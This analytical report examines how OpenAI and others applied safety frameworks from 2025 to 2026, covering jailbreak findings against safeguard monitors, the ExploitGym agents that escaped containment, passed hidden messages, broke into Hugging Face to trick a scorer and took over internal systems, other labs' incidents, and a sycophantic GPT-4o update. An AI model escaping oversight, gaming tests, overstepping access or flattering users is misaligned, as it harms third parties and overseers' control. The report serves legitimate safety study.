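On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejected the idea that it could "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards. It had already put early versions of these safeguards on o3, which was below High, and used the experience to fix problems.

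A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High. Rather than relying on a single test result, OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model past it.

The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers. The agent also partly completed a task that involved obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control. But seven experts who worked with a version that rarely refused requests found that its mistakes could set back someone with some experience by months. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said publicly that the company couldn't be sure the model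 would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors. The first identifies conversations about biology, and the second checks them for dangerous content and blocks it. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also bans users who persist, because it thinks making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated requests.

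Outside testers found weaknesses in the safeguards before the release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing safeguards that work across many dangerous requests. AISI had access to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, so finding these jailbreaks would have been harder for an ordinary attacker. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given AISI the updated system to retest. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

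In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, praised the precautionary rating as a practice others should copy. *ChatGPT Agent*, a less favourable review, complained that OpenAI hadn't stated whether it met its own security standard for High, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim. Both assessments are right, because the outside tests covered misuse by customers but not theft of the model's files.

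In August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason. The uncertainty remained more than a year later, when Astra's High rating in biology was still precautionary.

### Planning for High in cybersecurity

OpenAI based its cybersecurity warning on a steep rise in test scores. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI published these figures on 10 December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". It also announced a programme to give vetted defenders access to stronger abilities.

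The rise of 49 percentage points in three months may slightly overstate the underlying trend, because GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specialises in coding. It was still a good reason to start work, and OpenAI did so before it had a model it considered High.

Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'". However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out.

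OpenAI chose three tests in advance, one for each skill it found in past attacks that caused severe harm: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

Capture-the-flag scores, which had prompted the planning, had stopped rising by then, and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most in simulated network attacks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios where GPT-5.2-Codex had completed eight. On the consistency test, which OpenAI ran three times on each of 34 challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a gap of about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because it wasn't consistent enough, which suggests that a very small difference helped to change the rating.

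Irregular was less impressed. Its *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models used for comparison, and described High as a conservative position for deployment. The model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, which require planning over many stages.

### Known holes at launch

GPT-5.3-Codex had safeguards similar to ChatGPT agent's, adapted to cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted accounts that looked risky. People who often used the most sensitive abilities had to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI also sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

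On a hard set of examples, the main monitor caught 88.8% of the model responses it was supposed to catch, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were a real problem. OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers.

Testers hired to find universal jailbreaks spent 1,375 hours attacking this monitor and found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. That is about 230 hours for each complete jailbreak, but AISI built its own in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, AISI's jailbreak got prohibited answers to 77.8% of requests.

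OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found were "not blocking", meaning it could release the model and fix them afterwards. It argued that the monitor was only one of several safeguards, and that a user who got past it might still be caught. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had patched the universal jailbreaks that AISI found by the time it published the system card. Part of this difference could be justified because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. But it also shows that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves much undecided in advance, because OpenAI treated similar findings as problems to fix before one release and after another.

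At launch, OpenAI had not yet made GPT-5.3-Codex available through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. This was the closest thing to a delay, but in the system card OpenAI didn't attribute it to the High threshold. The release also led to an allegation that OpenAI had breached its framework over safeguards for internal use.

### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a general model, in March 2026 and gave it the same High cybersecurity rating as GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI again wrote that it couldn't be certain the model had High-level abilities. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks, completing 11 of 15 scenarios. But it solved five of the 11 long scenarios from Irregular that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely.

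That result makes the February decision look better. OpenAI had applied its High safeguards to a model that failed these scenarios, and a month later it had a model that solved almost half of them. If it had waited for clear evidence of such skills, it would still have been introducing the safeguards when it needed them to work.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 next, on 23 April. It had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). However, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that made the model produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

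With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to rule out Critical as well. It had Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, attack widely used, well-defended software for days at a time. Sol found flaws in browsers and other software and built parts of attacks on them, but never produced a complete working attack. Irregular and AISI found Sol somewhat stronger than GPT-5.5. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The simulated network had weak defences, so Sol's result was consistent with High but was not evidence of Critical.

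OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages. In June 2026, it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that it paired Sol with stronger safeguards and a phased release because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. General release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and warns that they could interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the outer layers of safeguards, Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of which viral mutations could cause a pandemic.

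OpenAI wrote that even the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, "do reach" High in cybersecurity. In February, it had given a High rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of capability. A firm rating followed about five months later.

The table applies the four questions to the five main cases.

| Release | What happened first | Rule invoked | What the company held back | What allowed release |
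|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Decision to prepare after the previous model, then higher test scores | ASL-3 threshold for weapons, not ruled out | No delay announced | Classifiers and security controls in place |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Public notice a month earlier, then small gains over o3 | High in biology, as a precaution | No delay announced | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and had patched the universal jailbreaks AISI found |
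| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Public notice eight weeks earlier, then passes on three tests | High in cybersecurity, not ruled out | API access, for reasons not given | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, with known jailbreaks still to fix |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Test scores close to those of GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, not ruled out | No delay announced | OpenAI applied its safeguards for High |
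| GPT-5.6 Sol, June and July 2026 | Tests that produced no complete attack on well-defended software | High in cybersecurity and biology, with Critical ruled out | General release, for at least nine days | Stronger safeguards and further testing during the preview |

### Is a pause the right measure of success?

Nothing in this record obviously counts as a stop. The companies argue that a framework is meant to ensure that protections exist by the time a model needs them, not to stop releases. In their view, a company that prepares early enough has no reason to delay, so a pause is a sign of bad planning. In August 2026, OpenAI cited its June 2025 biology notice as a case where the framework had already guided it through a transition.

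The record partly supports this defence. Both companies started work on safeguards before they had a model that they thought might need them. The ratings came early by outside testers' standards, and in cybersecurity later models showed that the caution was justified. Both companies also used the safeguards even though they blocked some legitimate users and took computing power to run.

But if a framework always ends in release, outsiders cannot tell whether it constrains the company. A company that had already decided to release every model on schedule could also publish a notice, add monitors, call the remaining risk acceptable and go ahead. It would have good reasons to add the monitors even without a framework, because a customer building a weapon with its product would be a disaster for the company.

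On-schedule releases are stronger evidence that a company's rule doesn't bind if safeguards are often late. Only three of these releases needed a new kind of safeguard: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose that a company that follows its rule has safeguards ready on time with probability p for each model. It will then release all three on schedule with probability p³, while a company that ignores its rule will always do so. If we start with a 50% chance that the rule doesn't bind, the three releases raise that chance to about 58% if p is 0.9 (p³ is about 0.73), and to about 89% if p is 0.5 (p³ is 0.125).

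The objection is only as strong as the belief that safeguards are usually late. Public notice came one or two months ahead and work began earlier, so it is plausible that safeguards are fairly likely to be ready in time. The unbroken run of releases is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and more releases that reuse the same safeguards will add little to it.

### What evidence would separate the two

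The most useful evidence would be a pass mark that the company set before testing its safeguards. If OpenAI had stated in January 2026 how many universal jailbreaks would block a release, or how many hours of expert work finding one had to take, outsiders could have checked the February results against that standard. Instead, it disclosed six complete jailbreaks and declared them acceptable at the same time. A company can make that judgement honestly, but without a standard set in advance, no test result would have required OpenAI to block the release.

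The planned launch date of each model and the date its safeguards were ready would also help, but companies rarely publish either. If the safeguards were ready well before the planned launch, that would support the defence. If the company finished them on launch day every time, the launch date would seem to have determined what counted as ready. An auditor could check these dates without seeing anything useful to attackers.

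Evidence that the Safety Advisory Group had rejected an earlier plan, and that leadership had changed the safeguards or the release date as a result, would be even more informative. It would show that the rule worked even though the model was eventually released. In the cases above, OpenAI published only the group's final, favourable conclusions.

If AISI keeps finding universal jailbreaks after release, the safeguards are weaker than the company hoped, but the company may still have followed its rule in good faith. Jailbreaks that testers reported before launch are better evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments. OpenAI promised to fix the ones it had called "not blocking", and an outside tester could check whether and how quickly it fixed them.

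## Incidents that no threshold prevented

The safeguards that OpenAI added at the High threshold protect the public from people who misuse its models. They could not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during a test inside OpenAI and involved no outside user. Released models have caused other harms in areas where the framework has no threshold.

### Fifty-four days

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant its agents to work on the tasks separately and without internet access. Instead, the agents found flaws in a service they shared, used it to communicate and reach the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to try to pass the test.

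OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report, both published on 26 August, show that the company had several chances to stop the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did | Distance from the first intrusion at Hugging Face (11 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents reach the internet against the rules and leave messages for each other | OpenAI reports no halt | 46 days before |
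| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the shared service | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown AI system | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 5 days after |
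| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Began stopping the test runs | 8 days after |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to stop the incident. Responders already knew that agents in a hacking test were using a shared message board and moving through the network. Nobody stopped the test, perhaps because hacking tests produce suspicious traffic even when they go well. But the agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

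On 5 July, OpenAI responded more forcefully by taking the service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and blocking the routes it knew about. But the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. So they repaired the software without dealing with the models' behaviour. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

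Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer.

By 19 July, agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. This activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert that day. OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, when investigators compared the stolen credentials with Hugging Face's records. It disclosed its role the next day.

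The emergency stop took at least ten days. OpenAI began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI has since started building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that it lacked a quick way to do so in July.

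### Why the framework did not act

Most of the duties at High apply when OpenAI releases a model. Only a small number of employees used the research prototype mainly responsible for the break-in, so those duties did not apply to it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the incident, estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

Sol was rated High but not Critical in cybersecurity, and it had gone on general release two days before the test agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Its part in the incident is consistent with that rating. One Sol agent repeated an attack that the research model had worked out and obtained limited information, but its attempts to get further failed.

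The research model's level is harder to determine. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown flaws to attack "hardened production environments". Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

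One argument against this reading is that hundreds of agents had pooled their work, which OpenAI believes made them far more capable than any one agent. The Critical threshold describes what a model can do, and ExploitGym's tasks are meant for agents working alone. A model could therefore test below Critical even if many copies of it, working together, did something that meets the threshold's description. If OpenAI wants its thresholds to give warning of this, it will have to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

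A Critical rating before July would have required safeguards during development. But OpenAI would have needed to run tests like ExploitGym to reach that rating, so the danger came from the testing that was supposed to detect it. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that once its investigation was complete, it would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee.

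One High requirement might have applied earlier, the one for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It is unclear whether a test counts as large-scale internal use. Few people worked with the research model, which suggests that it doesn't. But OpenAI was running many copies at once, with tools and for long periods, and the number of copies matters more for security than the number of staff.

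OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. After the incident, it found that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Without those protections, containment depended almost entirely on the isolated environment. Testing a model this way is reasonable only if the environment can withstand the abilities the test is meant to discover, which nobody knows beforehand.

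When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It had to use an openly available model on its own servers instead. Safeguards built for release thus slowed the defenders, while the attacking models ran without them.

Finally, OpenAI did not use its chain-of-thought monitoring on the ExploitGym runs. In this monitoring, AI models read other models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

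Better monitoring alone would not have been enough either. On 27 June, an alert did reach people who could have recommended a halt, and they decided against it. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts addresses this more directly because it makes stopping the default.

### Impossible tasks and a misunderstood scorer

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate why the agents behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the trouble usually began with tasks that were accidentally impossible. The test's developers had included software flaws that nobody could exploit in the way the task required. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

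OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

In July, OpenAI had explained the break-in as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

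Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that, during a run that helped produce the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. Some received rewards after doing so.

Capability thresholds mostly don't measure these causes. An equally capable model could give up on an impossible task or ask for help. OpenAI could have made the break-in less likely by removing the broken tasks or rewarding agents for reporting them, without changing any rating. Version 2 mentions misalignment as a route to severe harm, but OpenAI has no threshold for how inclined a model is to break rules.

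The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI could have left out some mistakes, though it had little reason to invent any.

### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it saw that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

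Anthropic had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but changed its mind after a longer analysis. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that some had been reckless. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

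Anthropic also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover it. Three of the four incidents involved released models or early versions of them, and Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company quickly decided to stop its tests, but only after the harm had occurred.

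In April, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because its staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. The freeze was for quality control, and Anthropic did not mention a capability threshold. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as flawed. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse behaviour, although that is hard to verify. The effort largely overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

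Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes this to an error in configuring the test. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. In three other cases, Google's models entered real companies' systems and stopped once they identified the systems as real. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about these cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that the models had caused no harm.

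Four of the leading developers had the same kind of incident within months of each other, despite their different frameworks. The open connections at Anthropic and Meta were ordinary mistakes that a checklist could have caught. Only OpenAI's agents are known to have escaped a closed environment by using an unknown flaw, and better configuration alone might not prevent another such escape.

### OpenAI's other cases

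On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

Nine days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Unlike a preparedness framework, this framework governs what OpenAI tells the public after something has gone wrong, and it contains no condition for releasing a model.

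The Australian government then revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, Kobie (2026) reports, and it is now one of several matters under official investigation.

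OpenAI published four more cases on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. It flagged two of them as "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The label came too late to have prevented them.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is, since nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered or how many billions of tasks the agents completed normally. But delays in learning about incidents matter for any rule that relies on evidence. The Medicare breach happened in June, and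 the staff who restarted the cyber tests on 7 July would have had more reason to wait if they had known about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a harmful release in an area without a threshold came a year earlier. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

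OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had run its usual checks before the release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also had safety tests, which focused mostly on what a malicious user could do, and a separate check of models that might advance the frontier for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

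None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the problem for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a particularly poor safeguard because people tend to enjoy flattery. This had already affected training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Asking another group of users whether they liked the result was therefore likely to repeat the mistake.

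Complaints spread over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, about three days after the faulty update had become fully available, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran GPT-4o on its own servers.

Afterwards, OpenAI adopted a rule that problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality, would count as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and not a measurement. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. The rule suits the failure that prompted it, because the testers' doubts would have counted as a reason to block that launch. But it is not part of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI did not state a level of sycophancy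 at which a launch must stop.

OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Tracked Categories on 15 April, ten days before the update. Keeping the category would probably not have helped, because a model can flatter people into bad decisions while remaining far below the old High level for persuasion.

### A death and a lawsuit

Some users were at much greater risk than others from a chatbot that agreed with them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the rollback could not have prevented his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

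According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation system had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations or brought in a person. If this is correct, the problem resembles that of 27 June 2026 in that a system detected danger but no rule required a stop. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

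One death is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but many people are exposed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If poor answers led to grave injury for one in 1,000 of them, about 1,200 people would be injured, close to the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition. Nobody has shown an effect of this size, and good answers might prevent more injuries than poor ones cause.

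Even a proven effect might not qualify for a Tracked Category, because harm spread over many separate conversations is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. The company has time to notice the harm and correct its model, as it did with GPT-4o. This makes some sense as a way to decide which dangers must block a release, but it means that the company learns about this kind of harm only after some people have suffered it.

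### Did the framework fail?

A defender of the framework could say that all these harms fell below or outside what OpenAI wrote it to prevent. This is correct for GPT-4o and for Adam Raine's death. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy or emotional reliance, and it told the public which categories it tracked. These cases are grounds for criticizing its choice of categories and its other safety work. They give little reason to conclude that the High and Critical thresholds don't work, since nobody had applied those thresholds to sycophancy or emotional reliance.

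The defence is weaker for Hugging Face. Nobody died, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, so this was not severe harm either. But cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, and the agents did much of what the Critical threshold describes. The framework also did little to limit the damage. It was limited because the agents were trying to pass a test, some of them refused to join in, and Hugging Face noticed the intruders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the models had already hacked another company when OpenAI's staff shut them down. Agents with the same access but a more destructive aim could have done much more harm before 19 July.

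Yet the published evidence is consistent with OpenAI having followed version 2 as written, apart from the open question of whether a large test counts as large-scale internal use. If OpenAI did follow it, the fault lies in the text, which assumes that the danger arises at release and, for Critical models, during development after someone has recognised the danger. Tests run before that recognition had no comparable protection. An internal rating of the research model from before July would help to settle whether OpenAI's conduct was also at fault. If OpenAI already suspected that the model was close to Critical, it should have been taking extreme care.

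OpenAI's changes support the view that the text had a gap. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers every use with tools. Like the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, this is an if-then rule tied to a level of ability, but it applies before anyone has finished testing the model. OpenAI could have written such a rule in 2025, when it already knew it would test hacking abilities with safeguards turned down.

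## The first Critical model: GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI was still repairing its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in when tests of Astra gave it another reason to slow down. Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and the company announced this the next day. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical in any category.

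On 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of its training and a hold on its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

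Outsiders can't calculate the length of Astra's delay from those 27 days, because the planned launch date was unclear even before the notice. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release", and OpenAI wrote in September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Astra was probably late, but the delay could have been anything from a few days to more than a month.

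### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer for different lengths of time. The table leaves out the emergency shutdown of the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident in July | Case by case, after checking each kind of work | The incident |
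| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | After the incident; exact date not given | After two weeks | Strengthening its training systems after the incident |
| Astra activities that did not meet the new security controls | 7 August | As each one met the controls; many were still waiting on 18 August | It could not rule out Critical |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Date not given | 28 August | Higher safety and security requirements for the training environment |
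| Some smaller experimental training runs | Date not given | Still on hold on 1 September | None given separately |

The pause of 7 August applied only to particular activities, not the whole model, so any Astra training run or test that already met the new controls could continue. The controls included isolation, monitoring and stronger encryption of the model's files. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and tests met these requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads did not yet. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

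Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers continued outside Astra. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

It is hard to judge how much this cost OpenAI. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't state what share of Astra's development had stopped. The only outside estimate Forlini gives, $4 million to $15 million, covers the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in, not the work it put off.

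### Was it the threshold or the incident?

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described them as part of a broader tightening of standards. But two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its training infrastructure.

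The dates favour the second account. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI made its threshold finding about Astra, so the finding can't have caused it.

Two other pieces of evidence also suggest that the incident caused the pause. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". And according to Astra's system card, OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and testing after the incident, "soon after" determined that Astra might be Critical, and then strengthened the controls. Early results from Astra may still have influenced the last days of the pause.

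The Critical threshold led OpenAI to take other measures. On 7 August, it paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to the model. It also delayed the release while it built and tested protections against misuse. The break-in alone gave it little reason to do that, since no outside user had been involved.

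Because of what happened in July, OpenAI wanted a safer training environment. It was also about to train successors to a model that might already be Critical. Either reason could explain why it put its largest run on hold.

Sam Altman's explanation leaves it unclear whether an incident or a test result prompted OpenAI to act. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That description would fit both a break-in by a poorly contained model and a high score in a hacking test. Axios took the remark to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but OpenAI's own tests later found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

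OpenAI would probably have paused training for two weeks even without Astra, because the pause came before the finding. But the pause wasn't inevitable. Anthropic had also discovered break-ins by its models, and Axios reports that in mid-August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

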